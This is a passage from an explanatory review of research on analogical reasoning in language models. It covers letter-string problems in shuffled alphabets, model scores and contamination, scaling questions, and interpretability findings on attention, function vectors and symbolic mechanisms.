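| Add the next letter | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
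| Move the last letter forward | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Move the first letter back | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Replace a letter that is out of place | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sort the letters | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Total | 40 of 60 | 30 of 60 |

Even with code, GPT-4 solved none of the 20 problems that involved a misplaced letter. In 16 of them, however, its answer followed another rule that fitted the example. Sorting problems can also fit more than one rule. If *x k l y w* changes to *x y l k w*, the intended rule is to put the letters in the order of the new alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For *h r q a j*, the first rule gives *j r q a h* and the second gives *h a q r j*. The second answer is less abstract, but it still follows a pattern in the example. Webb and colleagues report that GPT-4's strengths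 and weaknesses with code resembled people's reasonably well, with one clear exception.

The exception was adding a letter at an interval of two, where GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong. It used code to check the example only in the one it got right, and in the other nine it assumed an interval of one. Webb and colleagues again attribute the errors to counting. One could equally say that GPT-4 did not examine the relation in the example before applying it.

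### Does code turn the problem into a familiar one?

*Evaluating the Robustness* rejects the counting explanation. A solver can see which letter follows *b* in the shuffled alphabet without knowing that *b* is the sixth letter. The solver needs to apply the idea of a successor to the order in the prompt, which is what the altered problems were designed to test. Hofstadter and Mitchell had kept arithmetic out of letter-string problems so that the problems would test general analogy-making.

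The code also changes the problem by replacing letters with their positions in the unfamiliar alphabet. Suppose *b f z t* changes to *b f z n*, and the solver has to change *p d i c* in the same way. In numbers, the example becomes 6 7 8 9 changing to 6 7 8 10, and the new string becomes 21 22 23 24. Replacing 24 with 25 requires no skill with unfamiliar alphabets, because sequences like these are common in a model's training data. On this view, GPT-4 succeeded by removing the unfamiliar material that was the point of the test.

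Webb and colleagues answer that people also often restate an unfamiliar problem in familiar terms, and that mapping a new problem onto a known one is the main use of analogy in problem solving. They stress that GPT-4 wrote the conversion from letters to numbers without being told to, given only the shuffled alphabet and the problem. They add that language models can handle some unfamiliar problems without code, including the Digit Matrices and the strings that end in words like *warm* and *hot*.

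Hodel and West had published their problems before the training cutoff of the GPT-4 version that Webb and colleagues used, so GPT-4 might have memorized the answers. But an older version, whose training data ended before the problems appeared, did about as badly without code as the newer one. Webb and colleagues also tried a second shuffled alphabet and got nearly identical results with code. GPT-4 probably could not have memorized answers to problems in an alphabet they had just made up.

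This is weaker evidence against the claim that the language model lacked a general grasp of "next in this order". The model succeeded when combined with a program that did the lookups, but alone it got about one in five right. Whether the combined success counts as analogical reasoning in GPT-4 depends on whether one judges the whole system or the network by itself. For understanding what next-token training produces, the network's own performance is the relevant measure.

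Counting also explains only some of the failures on altered problems. Moving the blank in a Digit Matrix lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points, though it doesn't require finding positions in a shuffled list. Changing the order of the answers in the story test doesn't require this either, but Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4 chose the right story 18 times out of 18 when it came first and only 13 times out of 18 when it came second. People were right 78% of the time in either position. With only 18 stories, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the earlier UCLA data on GPT-4 showed the same bias.

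### The same alphabet in 2026

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave the shuffled-alphabet problems to five newer models. Each model answered 600 problems at each interval. The paper describes a setup with no code tool.

| Model | Interval of one | Interval of two | Weakest type at interval of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% | Add the next letter, 93% |
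| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% | Misplaced letter, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% | Sort, 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% | Misplaced letter, 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% | Misplaced letter, 7% |

Long and colleagues compare the models' results at an interval of two with the 51.5% that people scored in the study by Webb and colleagues. Four of the five models scored higher, and GLM-5.3 scored far lower.

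The human figure is probably lower than people could score with a little preparation. In the study by Hodel and West, students did about as well at an interval of two in the shuffled alphabet as they did on ordinary problems. Their practice problem used the new alphabet, while the one Webb and colleagues gave did not. The students also solved 18 problems each, including easier ones, while the online participants solved six. GPT-5.4's 97% is high regardless, but Qwen3.8-27B's 63% doesn't show that it is better than a person who has had some practice.

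Problems with misplaced letters were still difficult for several models. Long and colleagues gave credit only for answers that matched the intended one exactly, so a model that chose a different but valid rule, as GPT-4 often did, would get no credit. This could explain some of the low scores, but not GLM-5.3's overall result. Leaving out the misplaced-letter problems would raise Qwen3.8-27B from 63% to 75% at an interval of two, but GLM-5.3 only from 30% to 34%.

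GPT-5.4's result shows that, despite the earlier failures, a language model can solve analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet without running code. The conclusion about children and adults in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* may be right about the models it tested, but it can't be true of all language models.

The new scores don't show why GPT-3 and GPT-4 failed. GPT-5.4 could be better at keeping track of positions, as Webb and colleagues would expect, or better at inferring relations, or both. It may also number the letters in words while it reasons, much as GPT-4 did with a program. Lewis and Mitchell's objection to using code would then apply here too. Long and colleagues point out that accuracy alone doesn't show how a model reached its answers.

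GPT-3 matched or beat students on letter-string problems that used the ordinary alphabet, but mostly failed when the alphabet and the interval changed. Despite a later model's success, this is still good evidence that GPT-3's skill with letter strings was narrower than its original scores suggested.

Contamination is again a concern. Long and colleagues used only the alphabet that Hodel and West had published in 2023. Hodel and West had put their problems in a public repository, as had Webb and colleagues, so any of the five models could have trained on them. GLM-5.3's poor score shows that having the problems online doesn't guarantee success, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 had seen them. Webb and colleagues ruled out prior exposure for GPT-4 with code by making a second alphabet. Long and colleagues did not repeat that check, although they recommend testing other alphabets.

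### Why these scores can't measure the effect of size

The results from GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 don't establish that performance improves with scale. On Lewis and Mitchell's problems, GPT-3 did slightly better than GPT-4 and much better than GPT-3.5. They suggest that training the later models to chat may have made them worse at completing letter strings. OpenAI also has not published the sizes of those later models, so the order of release is a poor measure of scale.

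Accuracy also depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works on a problem before it answers, without changing its number of parameters. At an interval of one, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% at low effort and 99.2% at high effort. The lower score would have put it second to Kimi-K3. Long and colleagues ran the other four models at their providers' default settings, so some of the differences between models may come from how much reasoning each one did. Response time isn't a reliable measure of reasoning, because it also depends on the provider's computers. GLM-5.3 was the slowest of the five, at about 64 seconds per problem, and the least accurate.

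The models also come from five companies with different training data and methods. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, as its name indicates, and it beat GLM-5.3 by 33 points at an interval of two. Long and colleagues don't give the other models' sizes, and even with them, comparing two companies' models couldn't separate the effects of size and training.

Letter strings would suit a proper test of the effect of model size, because researchers can generate a new alphabet for every run. They could give the same problems to several sizes of one model family, with the same training and reasoning effort, and include the ordinary alphabet for comparison. If scores on both alphabets rose equally with size, larger models might simply be better at following the format. If the gap between the alphabets narrowed with size, that would be evidence that larger models depend less on familiar material.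 Asking each model to name neighbouring letters and measure the distance between two letters would show how much of any improvement came from keeping track of the alphabet's order.

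## What transformers compute when they solve an analogy

Even a perfect score on the VAT wouldn't show how a model solved the analogies, because more than one procedure can give the right answers to any finite set of items. Tests that change the first pair of words or the order of the alphabet rule out particular shortcuts, but a model could be using one that nobody has thought to check for.

Examining a model's internal state can help show whether it solves analogies by relational mapping or by word association. If a model solves *love : hate :: rich : ?* by relational mapping, its internal state should represent "opposite of" separately from the words *love* and *hate*. Replacing that representation with the one for "means the same as" should then change the answer from *poor* to *wealthy*. A model that only chose the word most strongly associated with *rich* would have no such representation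 to replace. Outside researchers can't run this test on GPT-3 because OpenAI never released its parameters, so the evidence comes from other models.

### How attention could support analogy

In 2023, Webb and colleagues conjectured that self-attention gives models like GPT-3 a way to compare things by similarity and a form of variable binding, both ingredients of analogy. Self-attention is a central part of the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most later language models.

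A transformer represents each token as a vector and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Attention is the step that moves information from one token to another. Each layer has one or more attention heads, which all do the same calculation with different parameters:

1. The head computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value.
2. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far. The result is larger when the two vectors point in similar directions.
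3. It turns these scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights and uses the total to update the token.

If q is the query, k_j is the key of token j and d is the length of these vectors, the weight on token j is

e^(q·k_j/√d) / Σ_m e^(q·k_m/√d)

Suppose a head is updating the last position in *love : hate :: rich :* and its scaled scores for the three words are 0, 2 and 1. If we ignore the colons, the weights are 9% for *love*, 67% for *hate* and 24% for *rich*, so most of the new information comes from *hate*.

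The dot product in step 2 provides the similarity comparison. Variable binding means attaching an item to a role that other items could also fill, as when x stands for 3 in one equation and 7 in another. In an analogy, *hate* fills the role "second word of the first pair". Attention can support variable binding because keys and values are separate, so a key can encode a word's role while its value encodes the word's meaning. A head whose query matches the key for "second word of the first pair" would retrieve *hate* in one problem and *steal* in another, with the same parameters.

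This explains how a transformer could solve analogies, but not why only some do. OpenAI's smallest GPT-3 model also had attention but scored far lower on the SAT analogies than the largest.

### A small transformer that learns an analogy

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), Minegishi, Feng and colleagues trained tiny transformers on an artificial world in which they controlled every fact. Their standard model had one layer and one attention head.

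The world has 20 entities in two groups of ten. Within the first group, each ordered pair of entities has a relation, drawn at random from 10,000 labels. The second group copies the pattern exactly. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara belong to the first group, and their counterparts in the second are Xavi, Yann and Zoe. If relation 17 leads from Ann to Bob, it also leads from Xavi to Yann. The model learns three kinds of fact:

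| Kind of fact | Given | To predict |
|---|---|---|
| Single relation | Ann, relation 17 | Bob |
| Composition | Ann, relation 17, relation 52 | Cara |
| Analogy | Ann, "counterpart" | Xavi |

Minegishi and colleagues held a tenth of the composition facts and a tenth of the analogy facts out of training and tested the model on them. The model can work out a missing composition fact, such as the link from Ann to Cara, by chaining two facts it has learned, from Ann to Bob and from Bob to Cara. To work out a missing analogy fact, such as the link from Ann to Xavi, it has to infer the link from the fact that Xavi is related to Yann and Zoe as Ann is to Bob and Cara.

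Composition and analogy depended on different kinds of facts. Withholding more composition facts delayed composition but had little effect on analogy. Removing many of the single-relation facts caused analogy to fail, while composition still worked.

The models first memorized the training facts, then learned composition, and learned analogy last. The delay before they learned analogy grew with the number of entities. In one setting with 1,000 relation labels, the ability to solve analogies appeared and then faded as training continued. Moderate weight decay, which keeps parameters small, helped the models learn analogy sooner, but a large amount prevented them from learning it, even though they still learned composition.

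The artificial world makes corresponding pairs unusually easy to identify. Each group has only 90 ordered pairs and there are 10,000 labels, so a label rarely occurs twice in the same group. A label that two groups share therefore nearly always identifies a single pair in each. In English, by contrast, "opposite of" links thousands of pairs. When Minegishi and colleagues used only 100 labels, the models did not learn the analogy.

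### The mechanism in the small model

Minegishi and colleagues found two parts to the solution. During training, the vectors of the two groups came to form similar shapes. They tracked this with Dirichlet energy, which here is the sum of the squared distances between each entity and its counterpart. If three pairs are each 2 units apart, the energy is 12, and if each distance shrinks to 1, the energy falls to 3.

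The second part works on these aligned vectors. Attention copies information about Ann to the position of the "counterpart" token, where the model adds it to that token's own vector:

Xavi ≈ Ann + counterpart

The same step leads from Bob to Yann and from Cara to Zoe. This is the parallelogram pattern from the Word2vec procedure, but the model learned it from relations alone.

The energy fell before accuracy on the missing analogies rose, and the energy rose again in the run where the ability faded. The "counterpart" vector also came to match the step from an entity to its counterpart as accuracy improved. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is mostly correlational. A stronger test would be to disrupt the alignment in a trained model and check whether the ability disappears.

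The mechanism can't explain all VAT items as it stands. If adding a fixed vector to *rich* gives *poor*, and adding it to *poor* gives *rich*, the vector must be zero, so no single vector can represent "opposite of" in both directions. The artificial task avoids this problem because it only requires counterparts in the second group. The VAT also has no token that prompts the model to find a counterpart. In a version of the artificial task without one, analogy still emerged, but accuracy tended to level off lower.

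### Wider models did not always do better

Minegishi and colleagues then varied the width of the model, meaning how many numbers represent each token. Composition improved steadily with width. Analogy did not:

| Width | Learning the analogy |
|---|---|
| 64 | Almost never succeeded |
| 128 and 256 | More likely to succeed |
| 512 | Harder than at 128 or 256 |

Deeper models also did worse at first, when the researchers used the same learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) for every model. Once they tried other rates, deeper models learned the analogy well. They report this check only for depth, so an unsuitable learning rate could also explain the poor result at width 512.

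The test was also very small. The standard setup has only ten analogy facts, so withholding a tenth of them leaves one test question per run. Minegishi and colleagues averaged three runs. If they kept these settings for the size comparison, each width's score is based on three questions.

The jump between 64 and 128 fits the idea that some minimum size is necessary. The result at 512 shows that adding parameters doesn't always help, at least when the rest of the training stays the same. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to fit the training facts, including some that don't align the two groups.

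Pretrained models mostly improve with size on the analogy tests described earlier, and this experiment does not show that large language models should get worse at analogies as they grow. Even its widest model had roughly 13 million parameters, about a tenth as many as OpenAI's smallest GPT-3 model, and it trained repeatedly on a small set of facts that it could memorize. The experiment suggests that some exceptions to the trend may occur because finding a general solution can depend as much on a model's data and training settings as on its capacity.

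### A proof that similar things can share properties

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, studied a different kind of analogy in a simplified transformer. They define an analogical argument about two things, A1 and A2, as follows:

- **Similarity premise:** A1 and A2 share some known properties.
- **Attribution premise:** A2 has a further property, C.
- **Conclusion:** A1 also has C.

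In Xu and colleagues' example, a finch and a pika both have feathers, and the pika is a bird, so the finch is a bird. Pikas are mammals, but the experiment measures whether the model transfers the property, not whether the conclusion is true.

Their main theorem is that training on both premises together is enough, with high probability, for the model to draw every such conclusion correctly. Learning that both animals have feathers pushes their internal vectors in nearly the same direction, and their cosine similarity approaches 1 as the vectors get longer. When the model then learns to map the pika's vector to "bird", it also maps the finch's vector to "bird" because the two are almost the same.

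The proof assumes that the vectors are very wide and that the similarity facts appear often enough in training. It gives no reason to expect extra width to be harmful, although the result at a width of 512 in the artificial world does.

The order of training also matters. A model can transfer the new property if it learns the similarities first, but if it learns them second, it can learn every training fact and still fail to transfer anything. This is partly due to the simplified setup, where the second phase of training changes only the last layer, so the vectors for the two animals can no longer move together. But Xu and colleagues report broadly similar behaviour in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

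Having feathers is an attribute of a single animal, and according to Gentner's theory, people discard this kind of similarity in an analogy. Xu and colleagues argue that their definition also covers four-term analogies if each pair is treated as one entity. *Love : hate* and *rich : poor* would then share the property of being opposites. But the proof starts with a vector for each single entity and doesn't cover how a model would form a vector for a pair. Forming that vector is the harder part of a VAT item.

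The definition also counts some cases of composition as analogy. Suppose a leads to b, b leads to c, and the training data also state that b leads to itself. Then a and b share the property of leading to b, so one can infer by analogy that a also leads to c. Xu and colleagues therefore treat this two-step inference as a form of analogy, while Minegishi and colleagues use the word only for a match between two systems of relations.

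### What large models represent

Minegishi and colleagues looked for their mechanism in two pretrained models, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The prompt described two groups of numbered items. Item 1 had relation *a* to item 2 and relation *b* to item 3, while item 6 had relation *a* to item 4 and relation *b* to item 7. The prompt then matched item 1 with item 6, and the model had to give the match for item 3. The correct answer was item 7.

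The smaller model gave the right answer a probability of 74%. In both models, the representations of corresponding items moved closer together in the later layers, at about the same point as the probability of the right answer rose. The researchers saw similar patterns in Llama models, and in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma on the difficult word analogies of E-KAR.

This is weaker evidence than the small-model results. Items 3 and 7 each come last in their group, so a model could match them by position instead of by relation. Performance also depended on notation. When the researchers removed the markers around the item numbers, the smaller model's probability for the right answer fell to 9%.

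Other researchers use probes, which are simple programs trained to extract information from a model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) compared probes with ordinary prompting at finding stories that illustrate the same proverb and at finding phrases with parallel structure in Augustine's Latin sermons. A score of 1 means that every true match ranks above every other candidate.

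| Method | Stories | Latin phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Prompting the same model | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Prompting Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Prompting GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Prompting Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that the small model holds information about the Latin phrases that prompting fails to bring out. But the probe's score of 0.93 may exceed the prompted model's 0.18 mostly because the probe could use the phrases' positions. Parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a method that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. The prompts removed this clue by listing the candidates in random order.

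On the story task, which is closer to analogy, probing revealed no ability beyond what prompting showed. The study is therefore weak evidence that prompting underestimates what models represent about analogies.

### Changing the relation inside a model

Interventions can test whether a model uses what it represents. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a method that isolates a relation and inserts it into a new problem. For opposites, it works like this:

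1. Give the model several pairs of opposites, such as *hot* and *cold*, and record the average output of each attention head.
2. Give it shuffled pairs that have no relation in common, so that it no longer has a reason to answer with an opposite.
3. Insert the recorded output of one head at a time, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Add up the outputs of the heads with the largest effects, typically about ten. The total is the function vector.

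Adding this vector while the model processes *rich* with no examples makes the model more likely to output *poor*. The original study found that function vectors only partly resemble the fixed step from one word to another in Word2vec. It concluded that they refer to a function the model can carry out. This avoids a problem with opposites, since a fixed step that leads from *rich* to *poor* can't also lead from *poor* to *rich*. The effects were strongest in the largest models the study tested.

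In *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026), Kang, Wu and VAT co-creator Lu measured the effect in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Across six relations, the model gave the right word 5% of the time without examples, 42% with a function vector, and 75% after the researchers tuned the vector on more word pairs without changing the model's parameters.

They then applied the method to four-term analogies. For each problem, they estimated how well the first pair fitted each of 118 known relations, much as BART represented a pair by how well it fitted a list of learned relations. They mixed the corresponding vectors in those proportions and inserted the mixture while the model completed the second pair. They tested the method on 40 analogies between distant subjects, such as *blindness : sight :: poverty : wealth*, and on the SAT analogies. They counted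 an answer as correct if the right word was among the model's top five.

| Model | Distant analogies, before and after | SAT analogies, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 355 million parameters | 22.5% → 43.0% | 19.8% → 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 57.5% → 74.0% | 52.7% → 58.8% |

The inserted relation clearly affects the answers, although 40 problems are too few to measure the gain precisely. The relation didn't help much on analogies between similar subjects, which Kang and colleagues think the models can solve by association. Even with the added relation, GPT-2 did worse than Llama 3.1 without it, so GPT-2's lower score is probably not due only to a poor grasp of the relation.

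Kang and colleagues built the mixture from labelled word pairs and trained the mixing step on 2,430 analogy problems, so these gains don't show that the models form the same mixture on their own.

### The heads that encode a relation may not drive the answer

A function vector taken from one kind of prompt may not work in another. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used seven relations, including three from the VAT (category, antonym and synonym), and presented each as English word pairs, word pairs in another language and multiple-choice questions.

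Function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts had almost nothing in common, even for the same relation. So the researchers also searched for attention heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of prompt format. They summed these outputs to make what they call a concept vector.

To compare the two, they gave Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters a prompt that mixed pairs of opposites with English-to-French translations and ended with *salty*. Without intervention, the model favoured the French translation and gave *sweet* only 2%. The table shows which token gained the most probability after they added each "opposite" vector:

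| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | *sweet*, +56 points | *sweet*, +49 points |
| French word pairs | *su*, the start of a French opposite, +31 points | *sweet*, +54 points |
| English multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | *sweet*, +35 points |

The concept vector carried the relation "opposite" across all three formats, while the function vector also carried information about the language or layout of its source. This is good evidence that large models represent the relation fairly independently of the particular words and format.

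But that representation may not usually produce the answer. In each model, the 20 highest-ranked heads on one measure included at most four of the 20 highest-ranked on the other. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier study by the same three researchers, had found that concept vectors have little effect when the prompt contains no examples of the relation. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, they led to the right answer 2% of the time, compared with 58% for function vectors.

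Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations. One group of heads may detect the relation while the other carries it out, which would look much like relational mapping. Or the concept heads may be a backup that the model rarely uses. In that case, the model would represent "opposite" abstractly but normally answer by a method more closely tied to the format.

### Following the relation from one pair to the other

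Lee and colleagues also traced how information moves within single analogies from their filtered set, such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". They blocked one earlier term at a time from passing information to the last position. Blocking *Persuasion* made little difference, but blocking *Jane Austen* or *1984* in the middle and upper layers clearly lowered accuracy.

They also translated the internal vectors for these terms into words. The vectors contained facts about the terms whether or not the model answered correctly, but the relation "author of" was missing much more often when the model answered wrongly. One would expect this pattern if the model needed the relation to solve the analogy.

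Some failures came later in the process. When errors remained after they had supplied a better first pair, Lee and colleagues copied the vector for the second term (here, *Jane Austen*) to the word "as". This corrected between 26% and 38% of the remaining errors, depending on the model. In those cases, the model seems to have encoded the information but not transferred it to the second pair. Earlier research suggests that people, by contrast, struggle to find the relation but can apply it fairly easily once they have it.

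The corrections are less specific than they appear, because the vector for *Jane Austen*, like the first pair itself, could help simply by making answers of a certain type more likely. The reported result is also the best among many combinations of layers, which probably makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is.

### Symbols in a large model

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct support for variable binding. Taylor Webb, the first author of the GPT-3 study, is also a co-author of this paper. It examines how Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters learns abstract rules from examples, such as that the third word repeats the first (*cat lamp cat*) or the second (*cat lamp lamp*).

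Yang and colleagues identified three stages. Heads in the early layers replace the words with variables, so that *cat lamp cat* becomes A B A. Heads in the middle layers use the pattern in the earlier examples to predict the next variable. Heads in the later layers then retrieve the word that the variable stands for. If the new example begins *door spoon*, the model predicts A and retrieves *door*.

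This is close to what Webb and colleagues had conjectured about attention. However, the rules depend only on whether two words in the prompt are the same. Solving a VAT item requires information about what the words mean, such as that *love* and *hate* are opposites, and a model with this mechanism could still lack that information.

At least the first stage of the mechanism doesn't require a model with billions of parameters. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on such a task, and they developed the heads that turn words into variables. The transformers applied the rule to new examples by rotating their internal vectors.

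### Right answers without a shared idea of "next"

Large models represent some relations more generally than others. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues looked for attention heads in Llama 3.1 that encoded the relations "next" and "previous" consistently across tasks. They scored each head by how closely its similarity pattern matched the relations, with 1 as a perfect match. The best head for relations such as "opposite of" scored 0.75, but no head scored above 0.16 for "next" and "previous".

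The 70-billion-parameter model still correctly answered 98% of questions about the next or previous item in familiar lists, such as the days of the week. On letter-string problems, its accuracy was 35% with the ordinary alphabet, 10% after the researchers moved two letters, and zero after they moved ten. They tested only 20 problems per alphabet, but the drop resembles what Lewis and Mitchell found in GPT models.

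Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the model handles "next" separately in each familiar list, which would explain why it fails when the order is new. Their method detects only representations that appear as similar directions in the model's vectors, so it could have missed a more complicated representation.
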